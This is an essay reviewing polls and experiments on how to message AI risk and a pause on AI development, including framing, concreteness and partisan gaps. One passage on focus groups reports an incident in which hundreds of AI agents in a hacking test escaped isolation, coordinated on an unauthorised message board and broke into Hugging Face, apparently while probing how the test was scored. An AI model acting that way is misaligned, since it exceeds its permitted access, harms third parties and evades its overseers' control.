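
| Change in the message | Evidence |
|---|---|
| "You must" becomes "consider" | Many health experiments; none found on an AI pause |
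| The demand comes with a reason | Tested on thermostat settings |
| "Stop now" becomes "not until shown to be controllable" | No randomised comparison found |
| A ban becomes mandatory standards | Polls show a large difference, but the policies differ |

In an AI Policy Institute poll, 82% of voters said companies should show control first, but the institute didn't ask the same question with an unconditional demand, so the result can't show whether the condition affects support. A fair test would keep the halt and the condition for ending it the same and change only the order and tone, so that the policy couldn't explain any difference in support. One group could read "Stop training now. Resume only after showing control", and another "Show control before training resumes".

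### Is calling for a pause bad politics?

Some people who worry about AI think campaigners should avoid the word "pause". *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* (Clare, 2023) compares campaigners with opponents of house-building in Britain, who rarely say they oppose houses. They say they want affordable homes and protection for the countryside, and the conditions they win can prevent building anyway.

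Clare recommends a similar approach to AI. Campaigners would ask for independent safety audits, public reports on risk, and compensation for people who lose their jobs to automation. They would also ask that companies not release a powerful new model unless they can prove it is safe. Clare argues that these demands would attract support more easily than a pause and would be closer to what most worried people want, which is safe progress.

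If no company could meet the requirements, though, they would in effect be a pause. Opponents would probably point this out, and voters who had supported "standards" might feel deceived. The approach is safer for campaigners who would accept development continuing once companies met the requirements.

Rethink Priorities' polling partly supported Clare. In its 2023 survey, 70% of Americans wanted AI regulated roughly as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 21% didn't. Support led opposition by 49 points, compared with 26 for a pause. The reply to Clare was that a pause was popular too, so the gap is smaller than the comparison with house-building suggests. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 forced-choice questions, voters preferred standards to a ban and a ban to no regulation, which fits both points.

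A demand can be popular with voters and still be bad politics. In 2026, after Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centres, Leicht, who works on international AI policy, restated the case against a pause. He argued that support from the left and right wings of Congress would put off the moderates whose votes a law needs. Moderates could even gain by condemning the pause, since that would be an easy way to show that their own proposals weren't hostile to technology or growth.

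Campaigners often hope that a radical demand will make milder ones look reasonable. Leicht replied that this requires moderates who share the radicals' aims, and that Democratic moderates had rejected the moratorium's premise within hours. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* answered that Leicht assumed a stable political climate even though AI was gaining salience faster than any other issue. It also argued that passing a law that doesn't solve the problem is not a success.

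Amodei's essays from later that year fit both accounts. He rejected a general pause, much as Leicht had predicted people seeking a middle position would, but he still wanted development to slow and the government to have the power to halt it temporarily.

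## Do concrete harms persuade better than abstract dangers?

When Americans have to choose between messages, they find those about jobs and children more compelling than those about extinction. A story about a real incident also seems to make an AI catastrophe more believable. But no experiment seems to have compared a concrete argument for a pause with an abstract version of the same argument. Most studies compare different dangers, so people may be responding as much to what they already worry about as to how concrete the message is.

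### Why concreteness might matter

Concrete harms may persuade better partly because they are easier to recall. Tversky and Kahneman suggested in 1973 that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Someone who has read about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot can recall that case, but no AI takeover has happened for anyone to recall. In a common experiment on this idea, participants list either a few or many examples of something. Those who struggle to list many tend to conclude that there is less of it. Weingarten and Hutchinson's 2018 meta-analysis of 263 studies found a medium-sized effect on average, but how easy the task felt explained only a third to a half of the effect.

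A second reason is the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to do more for one particular person than for many anonymous ones. In a well-known 2007 experiment, people gave more to a charity after reading about one hungry girl than after reading statistics about hunger. Later evidence for the effect is weak. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis found an average correlation of about 0.05, equivalent to a difference of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Maier, Wong and Feldman's 2023 replication of the 2007 experiment, with about 1,000 people, found no effect on donations.

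The third comes from construal level theory, according to which people think about distant things in abstract terms and about near things in detail. An event can be distant because it is far away, in the future, unlikely, or something that would happen to other people. For many readers, extinction caused by AI seems both far in the future and unlikely. A 2015 meta-analysis by Soderberg and colleagues found that distance had a medium-sized effect on how abstractly people think, but Maier and colleagues adjusted for publication bias in 2022 and concluded that researchers had substantially overestimated the theory's effects. The theory also describes how people think about distant events, and doesn't directly predict that adding details will persuade anyone to prevent them.

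### The same danger told two ways

The best evidence on concreteness in messages about AI comes from an honours project led by Tabi Ward, *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*. Ward and her colleagues wrote short stories about dangers such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics on the size of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

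Concern rose after every story, but significantly more after those about individual victims. Readers also rated these stories as more vivid, and the difference in vividness statistically explained the difference in concern. Because both versions covered the same danger, the result is better evidence that concreteness persuades than a comparison of different dangers, such as job loss and extinction, would be.

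The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only story about a hypothetical future event, while the others came from news reports. So a writer can describe a danger concretely before it has happened, and a campaigner who wants to talk about catastrophe could tell a story about one person instead of switching to a more familiar harm.

The study measured concern, not support for a policy. With about 900 readers per version, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.13 standard deviations, so a statistically significant difference could still be small. It is less certain that vividness explains the main result, since people may have called a story vivid because it alarmed them. One commenter on the study wrote that greater concern is a good sign only if people have also understood something true about the danger.

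### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argued that campaigners should stop leading with extinction. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which aims to mobilise the public on AI risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three for each of six themes. They kept the messages similar in length and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

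Each respondent answered 15 best-worst questions, picking the most and least compelling of four random messages each time. The survey aimed to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A typical respondent saw each of the 18 messages three or four times (15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3), so the sample judged each message about 3,500 times, which is enough to rank the themes fairly precisely.

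| Theme | Result | Who responded most |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages | People aged 65 and over; women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Picked as least compelling more often | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | The same, but about zero without its weakest message | People aged 35 to 44 |
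| Existential risk | Lowest average score | People aged 18 to 24, who still ranked it fourth of six |

A score of zero means people picked a message as the most compelling about as often as the least compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk came last across all demographics, but in their detailed results it came last or second-to-last in most groups and fourth among the youngest adults.

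Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low ranking partly with terror management theory, although researchers have struggled to replicate its effects. They also cite people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth, which makes a scenario of rapidly improving AI feel unrealistic, and the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of these mechanisms in messages about AI.

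Trippenbach and colleagues also cite as evidence that people rarely search Google for "AI extinction". Those searches rose in August 2025, when searches for "AI suicide" rose much more after news coverage of a 16-year-old's death. Searches for "AI regulation", previously close to zero, rose at the same time. This suggests that a concrete story can draw attention to regulation, though people may search for a subject because it is in the news without wanting to do anything about it. Trippenbach and colleagues call the search data illustrative but limited.

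### What the ranking can't show

Best-worst scores only measure themes relative to each other. If they count "most compelling" votes minus "least compelling" ones, they always add up to zero, so some themes must score below zero even if all six would increase support for regulation. For example, extinction could come last even if messages about it raised petition signing by 4 points, because messages about jobs might raise it by 6. Trippenbach and colleagues call extinction ineffective, which would be wrong in that case.

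The messages could rank differently if researchers measured changes in opinion. Many people already worry about jobs, so they may find a message about jobs compelling without learning anything from it. In the Oxford experiment on fearful and hopeful articles, the fearful article, which was entirely about catastrophic risk, raised support for a six-month pause.

People are also poor judges of what will make them act. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the activist group Extinction Rebellion to test advertisements for local climate events on more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* (2026), urgent instructions did better in the trial than polite invitations, even though people had said they preferred gentle messages.

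The Seismic study also doesn't isolate concreteness, because the themes differ in many other ways. Jobs are close to most people's lives, but they are also a familiar political issue, and Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and living costs made people more worried about them. Messages about children attract sympathy whether or not they contain details. If concreteness alone decided the ranking, weapons of mass destruction shouldn't have ranked above mental health, which concerns harms already happening to individuals.

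The weakest mental-health message also counts against that explanation. It was a one-sentence story told by someone who had used AI as a therapist until it made them doubt what was real. The story was personal and easy to picture, but it did badly enough to pull down the average for the whole theme. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the messaging tactic. That supports talking about jobs, but it weakens the case that messages about jobs work because they are concrete.

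Finally, someone persuaded by a message about jobs may not want a pause. They could instead ask for job guarantees, retraining, or limits on layoffs, all of which would let companies keep training larger models. Or they may not want the government to do anything. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

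A better experiment would vary the theme and the concreteness separately. Some participants could read about job losses and others about loss of control over AI. Half of each group would read about a specific case and the other half a general description. All of them would then choose between a pause, safety standards, job protection and no new law. With about 4,900 participants, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point effect of concreteness across both themes. Detecting a 4-point difference in that effect between the themes would take about four times as many participants.

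### Britain has a different favourite

A British trial in March 2026 also found that messages about extinction did worst, but a different theme did best. The 3,467 participants read about AI harms, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder, describes the trial. It came from a plan by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, to test AI messages because the lab thought there was virtually no research on how to get people to act on AI governance (*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its funding proposal on Manifund).

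On the trial's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing a petition is a stronger measure than picking the most compelling slogan, but the overall figure doesn't show which messages led people to sign.

The Seismic study didn't test environmental messages, so it couldn't have ranked them first. Jobs came first in that study but well behind the environment in the other, perhaps because the studies tested different themes or because Britons and Americans have different concerns. Extinction ranked low in both studies, and since their methods differed, this result is less likely to be an artefact of one survey design.

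According to the essay, anger was the only emotion that predicted whether people would act. They were also more willing to act on harms that were happening now and on harms to people they felt responsible for. But immediate harms can be abstract, as in "AI is changing the labour market". A news report about an AI system breaking into a company's computers describes a harm that is both immediate and concrete.

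The essay compares the trial's results with real protests. PauseAI's largest demonstration, in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people, while a petition against one proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing a petition takes less effort than travelling to a march, so the two numbers aren't comparable. The residents also had a local decision they could influence. As with fear appeals, people may have acted because they thought the petition would work, not only because they could picture the harm.

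### A real incident in the script

Focus groups suggest that a concrete example can help people take a catastrophic risk seriously. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants rated a script in favour of safety guardrails as they listened, then discussed it. They also heard a script by an imagined opponent who was optimistic about technology.

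In the first round, the script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like speculation in July now seemed plausible to both liberals and conservatives.

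The break-in took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

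METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. The incident is therefore good evidence that a developer can lose control of its systems during a test, but it doesn't show that such systems would try to kill people. A frightening story may lead listeners to make that further inference more easily than the evidence justifies. OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August, after the last focus group, so participants had heard an earlier account.

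Engagious credits the story with a sizable persuasive effect, but it changed other parts of the script at the same time. The second version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. Any of these changes could have made the script more persuasive, as could two more weeks of news or differences between the participants in the two rounds.

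Small, hand-picked groups can't settle the question, and Engagious doesn't report how many people took part. The optimistic script also made weak arguments, and participants didn't believe its claims about miraculous gains in health and food production. A skilled opponent would probably write a better script, and might point out that OpenAI had contained the agents.

The script didn't call for a pause. It ended with six safeguards:

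- safety tests by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on chips
- the freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more power for citizens over data centres

Conservatives accepted government regulation grudgingly. Because they distrusted bureaucracy, they were more receptive to these specific measures than to "more regulation." Some conservative men worried that China wouldn't restrain itself if America did, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the measures too, but some doubted that companies would comply or that the government could enforce them.

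People therefore seemed to prefer concrete policies as well as concrete dangers. This could be because specific measures sound limited, while "more regulation" could mean almost anything. But Engagious didn't test an equally specific pause, such as a six-month pause on training above a stated level.

Participants in the first round had supported the six safeguards whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. So the Hugging Face story seems to have changed what people believed about the danger, but they hadn't needed it to support the safeguards. The story might matter more for a stricter policy, such as a halt, that is harder to justify by present harms alone.

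The story may have worked because it gave people a precedent. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar argument about *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion even though its subject was as catastrophic as an AI takeover. They point out that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. On this view, campaigners can warn effectively of a catastrophe if the audience has already seen a smaller version of it.

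### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Some critics think that talking about extinction does harm by drawing attention away from what AI is already doing to people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments in February, May and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 participants through Prolific, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

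One group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short introduction. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they read consistently. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

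| Effect of existential headlines, compared with no headlines | Earlier experiment | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (just short of significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

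The table uses significance after a correction for testing many outcomes, which matters here because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses.

Existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The main exception was in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, a fall of 0.42 points. This didn't happen again in June. The 95% interval for the June result, estimated from the published p-value, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as May's.

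Participants in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. But they thought the two would have a similar impact if they happened. That may be why extinction ranks so low in message tests. People seem to accept that a catastrophe would be serious but doubt that it will happen. An example such as the Hugging Face break-in addresses that doubt.

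Participants rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, but legislators and newspapers have limited time and space. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the experiments are evidence against the idea that existential warnings distract individuals from other dangers, but leave open whether these warnings affect the political agenda, research funding or regulators' attention. Reading five headlines once is also different from being exposed to years of news coverage.

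*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps of the broader claim, common among critics, that warnings of extinction increase hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction, and even if the warnings did increase investment, this wouldn't necessarily reduce attention to present harms. The paper does accept that technology executives who oppose regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from present harms.

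### Leading with jobs when the worry is extinction

If everyday harms get more attention, campaigners who mainly fear extinction could talk about those harms instead. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with jobs, children and relationships, then turning public pressure into laws that also reduce catastrophic risks. The technology founder who described the British trial similarly argues that allies can be strategically useful without sharing the campaigners' beliefs.

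Critics could call this a bait-and-switch. A parent who joins a campaign to protect children from chatbots may not want to help stop the training of frontier models, and could reasonably feel used on learning that this was the organisers' main goal. If opponents exposed the deception, people might also doubt the campaign's honest claims about children.

Campaigners can reply that the harms are real, and that nobody has to begin with their greatest fear. Someone can care about both children and extinction. The two concerns may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI systems could make other existential risks worse. If so, reducing present harms would also help reduce those risks. But the argument is theoretical, and the paper calls it a first step.

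The charge also depends on what campaigners disclose. In the Engagious script, listeners heard about jobs and children first, then the Hugging Face incident, then possible catastrophes, and finally the proposed laws. They could accept the earlier claims and reject the later ones. Choosing that order is much easier to defend than handing out a leaflet about jobs from a group that never mentions its main purpose.

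A second reply is that the same laws would help with both kinds of harm. Trippenbach and colleagues give the example of suicides linked to chatbots, which could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection. Regulators could later use the same measures against catastrophic risks. This is plausible for institutions, because once a law lets inspectors into a company for one purpose, it is easier to let them in for another. But testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm doesn't show whether developers could control a more powerful model.

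The overlap is smaller for a pause. The table is an inference from what would most directly address each harm, not a finding from any study.

| Harm | Direct remedies | Would they slow frontier training? |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Retraining, job protection, support for workers | Little, unless they reduce demand for AI |
| Harm to children | Age limits, testing, liability | Slightly, if testing delays releases |
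| Strain on water and electricity | Limits on data centres | Possibly, if many places adopt them |
| Loss of control | Proof of control before further training | Yes |

Companies and politicians could meet the public's demands without slowing frontier development. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns could end with parental controls or other shallow measures that satisfy people without giving regulators new powers. They think campaigners can avoid this by presenting each harm as evidence that AI needs broader governance.

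After the British teenager Molly Russell died in 2017, her father spoke publicly about the harmful material that Instagram had shown her. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits the campaign that followed with helping to produce the Online Safety Act, a much broader law that the government later extended to AI chatbots. This precedent is encouraging, but the essay uses it because the campaign succeeded. The essay also discusses American gun control, where years of protest after school shootings didn't produce the federal law that campaigners wanted. In addition, the Online Safety Act regulates online services, whereas a pause on AI development would restrict what companies may build.

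Campaigns about particular AI harms haven't yet joined into a larger movement. Social Change Lab, writing in Waging Nonviolence (2025), described them as disparate and local, with facial recognition as one example. The technology founder says the least proven claim in the argument is that the remedies overlap. Researchers could test part of that claim by recruiting people who had signed a petition about children or jobs, offering them a law that dealt only with that harm, and asking how many still wanted limits on frontier training.

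## How do people of different politics respond?

Suppose 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, and a researcher then shows a warning to a random half of each party.

| | Without the message | With the message | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 76% | 81% | +5 points |
| Republicans | 54% | 59% | +5 points |

The warning moved both parties by the same amount. Democrats were more worried to begin with, so the middle column alone could make the warning seem to work better with them. Finding out whether the parties respond differently to the same message requires an experiment, because a poll can only show where each party starts. Experiments on other political issues suggest that the parties usually respond alike, but no experiment on AI seems to have been large enough to check.

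Whether two groups respond equally also depends on the scale. In the example, the warning persuaded about a fifth of the Democrats who didn't already agree (5 out of 24) but about a ninth of such Republicans (5 out of 46). Persuasion researchers usually compare percentage points or standard deviations, and by those measures the effects are the same.

### How far apart the parties start

The starting figures in the example are real and come from the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. In that poll, 64% of all respondents said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). If each party made up about 40% of the sample, the margin of error on the 22-point gap is 6 or 7 points, so the parties clearly differ.

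The parties look much closer in the June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute, which calls partisan differences "negligible". In that survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The institute says the gaps on its main safety questions are two to six points, but the figures it lists differ by one to five.

An April 2025 poll by political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst got results between these two. In it, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity, and 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict government regulation. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues write that the parties are "of one mind" on regulation, partly because party made no significant difference once they accounted for ideology, age, income and other traits. But much of the difference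 between the parties is ideological. Their analysis suggests that a conservative Democrat and a conservative Republican hold similar views on regulation, even though Democrats overall were 12 points more likely to want it to be strict.

The partisan gaps were wide again in an October 2026 survey of 2,545 adults by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction. The reprint by The Pulse of NH also reports that 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

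| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 84% | 83% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| Guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| AI will threaten humanity's future | 60% | 53% | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 |
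| Strict government regulation | 66% | 54% | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | ABC News, October 2026 |
| Temporary ban rather than no regulation | 73% | 56% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow, September 2026 |
| Government does too little to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | The Pulse of NH, October 2026 |

A reporter could therefore defend either headline, "the parties agree about AI" or "the parties are 26 points apart." Still, a majority of Republicans took the more cautious position in eight of the nine rows.

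### Why the gap depends on the question

Nearly everyone agreed with the statement about an off switch, which left little room for the parties to differ. We can allow for this by comparing odds, the number who agree for each person who doesn't. On the off switch, the odds were 7.3 for Democrats and 4.9 for Republicans, a ratio of 1.5. On whether AI is developing too fast, they were 3.2 and 1.2, a ratio of 2.7. Near the middle of the scale, a ratio of 1.5 would be a gap of about 10 points, such as 70% against 60%. The lack of room can therefore explain why the gap on the off switch was 5 points instead of 10, but not the remaining difference of about 12 points from the 22-point gap on speed.

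The widest gaps in the table are on questions about what is happening now, under a Republican president. Democrats who say that AI is moving too fast, or that the government is doing too little, may partly be judging Donald Trump. In the October poll, 92% of Democrats disapproved of his handling of AI. In May 2026, CBS News similarly found that Democrats doubted that government policy would ensure proper use of AI, while Republicans were divided. An off switch, by contrast, is a rule for the future that people can support without blaming anyone.

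Older surveys fit this explanation. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited, and about half were more concerned in both June 2025 and June 2026. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, under a Democratic president. In the 2025 survey, within months of Trump's return, the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to a reprint titled *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Party leaders' statements about AI could have produced the same pattern.

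Support for a ban also depends on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between a temporary ban and no regulation, 56% of Republicans chose the ban, while 24% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats chose no regulation. When the choice was between mandatory standards and no regulation, only 9% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats chose no regulation. Most Republicans who chose no regulation in the first question apparently disliked the ban rather than regulation in general. When the choice was between the ban and standards, 18% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats chose the ban.

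The institute's published answers show a 17-point partisan gap on the ban, and 12-point gaps on whether the government should focus on safety or opportunity and on whether it should review AI models much as it reviews new drugs. The text of its report also includes a 14-point gap on banning local data centres when the alternative is to allow them without AI rules (63% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans). All four are larger than the 11-point gap on export controls, which the institute describes as the widest in its study.

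The survey included only about 339 Republicans and a similar number of Democrats. Allowing for weighting, the margin of error on the gap between them is roughly 7 points for the off switch and 10 for the ban. The 17-point gap on the ban is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 5-point gap on the off switch could be zero or as large as 12, so the parties may disagree about it more than the survey found.

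Some of the difference between polls may reflect a real change in opinion, because the widest gaps come from the autumn of 2026, after a summer of incidents with AI agents. But gaps ranged from 1 to 17 points within the institute's June survey alone, so their size also depends on the question asked, even with the same date and sample.

State polls can differ from national ones. In Georgia, 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,000 likely voters in October. The gap was wider on building more data centres, which 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed. Nationally, 58% of Republicans opposed a new data centre in their own community, but the Georgia question was about construction in general, which can sound less threatening.

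### Shared worries and different reasons

In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both parties thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. Democrats cared more about environmental harm, while Republicans cared more about growing the economy and competing with countries such as China, the Los Angeles Times reports.

Support for specific policies shows a similar pattern. In the institute's June survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to favour export controls on AI software and hardware (72% to 61%), testing for national-security risks (65% to 56%) and cybersecurity requirements for developers (71% to 65%). Democrats were more likely to favour government-led safety standards (67% to 61%) and working with other countries on shared standards (55% to 49%). Given the margins of error, only the difference on export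 controls is clear by itself. It matches a result from June 2024, when 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats wanted to make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*.

Democrats care about national security too. When the institute asked people to choose between keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and giving developers freedom to innovate, 77% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans chose the first. Democrats seem to share the goal but to be less keen on using export controls to achieve it.

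Democrats and Republicans disagree more about AI's effect on economic inequality than about its effect on jobs. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, 66% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality, while majorities of both parties saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. People's expectations about jobs may matter more than their party in how they view AI. In its September survey, CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways, while views didn't closely follow age or partisanship.

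Democrats and Republicans both distrust AI companies. In a December 2025 poll for Demand Progress, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, 8% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to put enough emphasis on safety. In the same poll, 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans thought technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI* (2025).

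A concern that matters to a group can still lead it away from supporting a slowdown. Someone who worries about China may support export controls and security tests while wanting American companies to train larger models as quickly as possible. Poll wording can hide this conflict. In TIME's 2024 poll, 75% of people in both parties preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible, but the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a Republican could choose it for security reasons without wanting development to slow.

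### Are younger or older people more worried?

*Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 70% of people under 30 and 60% of people aged 60 and over said AI was developing too fast in the AP-NORC poll. Pointer writes that these respondents think AI "should be slowed", but the poll question didn't ask that. The AI Policy Institute found the opposite age pattern on a different question. In its poll, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over.

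This is partly because the institute asked people to weigh concern against excitement. Young voters were more than twice as likely as the oldest voters to be mainly excited (26% to 12%), and more of them were neutral or unsure. A 25-year-old who enjoys using AI can still think companies are developing it too fast.

Young people have also become more wary of AI. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reported that in May 2025, 91% of baby boomers wanted companies to take their time over AI, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials. Fox News reported that by December 2025, people under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want a slower pace, and the share of under-30s who were very worried had risen 13 points in two years. Gallup (2026) found that Americans grew less positive about AI in 2026, especially young adults. In March 2026,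 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that Generation Z was the most pessimistic generation about jobs.

But this change can't explain the institute's result, because its survey came later, in June 2026. On one AI question the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked in February and March, 53% of people aged 18 to 29 answered negatively, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over.

The institute's use of opt-in panels may matter, because some young members rush through surveys or answer at random to earn the reward, and the institute's attention checks may not have caught all of them. Random answers pull every result towards the middle, and the youngest group's results fit that pattern. Its members were less likely than voters overall to want an off switch (74%, compared with 86%) and to prefer required government review to voluntary review (50%, compared with 65%). They were also less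 concerned and more excited about AI. Another possibility is that young voters really are more relaxed about AI than young adults who don't vote.

AP-NORC and Ipsos recruit their panels at random, so their polls better represent all adults. In the October Ipsos poll, 65% of adults under 30 and 53% of those 40 and over thought AI was bad for society. By then young adults were probably at least as critical of AI as older people, though not necessarily on every question. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports another poll in which people over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say the use of AI was moving too fast.

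### Do partisans move in parallel?

Psychologists long suspected that the same evidence could push people who disagree further apart. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment read about two studies, one suggesting it deterred murder and one suggesting it didn't. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing and reported that its views had become more extreme.

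The participants were reporting how their own opinions had changed, which people do poorly. Guess and Coppock (2020) revisited the question in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* by randomly assigning the information people received and comparing their opinions afterwards. Across three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, they found no general tendency for people to move away from evidence they disliked.

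*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) collects many persuasion experiments. People on both sides usually shifted their views slightly towards the information they were given, and by similar amounts, even when they had started far apart. They could dislike a message or rate its evidence as weak and still move towards it. An argument that conservatives criticise in a focus group may therefore still have persuaded them.

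Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments on political advertisements with about 34,000 people, mostly during the 2016 presidential campaign. Seeing an advertisement changed ratings of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effect varied little with the viewer's party or the advertisement's content. When effects are this small, most studies could not detect a difference between parties even if a message worked twice as well for one of them.

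People of different politics don't always move in parallel, however. Coppock's claim is about information such as facts and arguments. If people also learn from a message which party supports a policy, they may respond to the party instead. The content of a message can also lead to different responses. In the solution aversion experiments, the proposed remedy affected Republicans' belief in global warming but not Democrats'. A 2024 study by Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven ways to increase concern about climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The effects were small and largely limited to people who weren't already sceptical of climate change.

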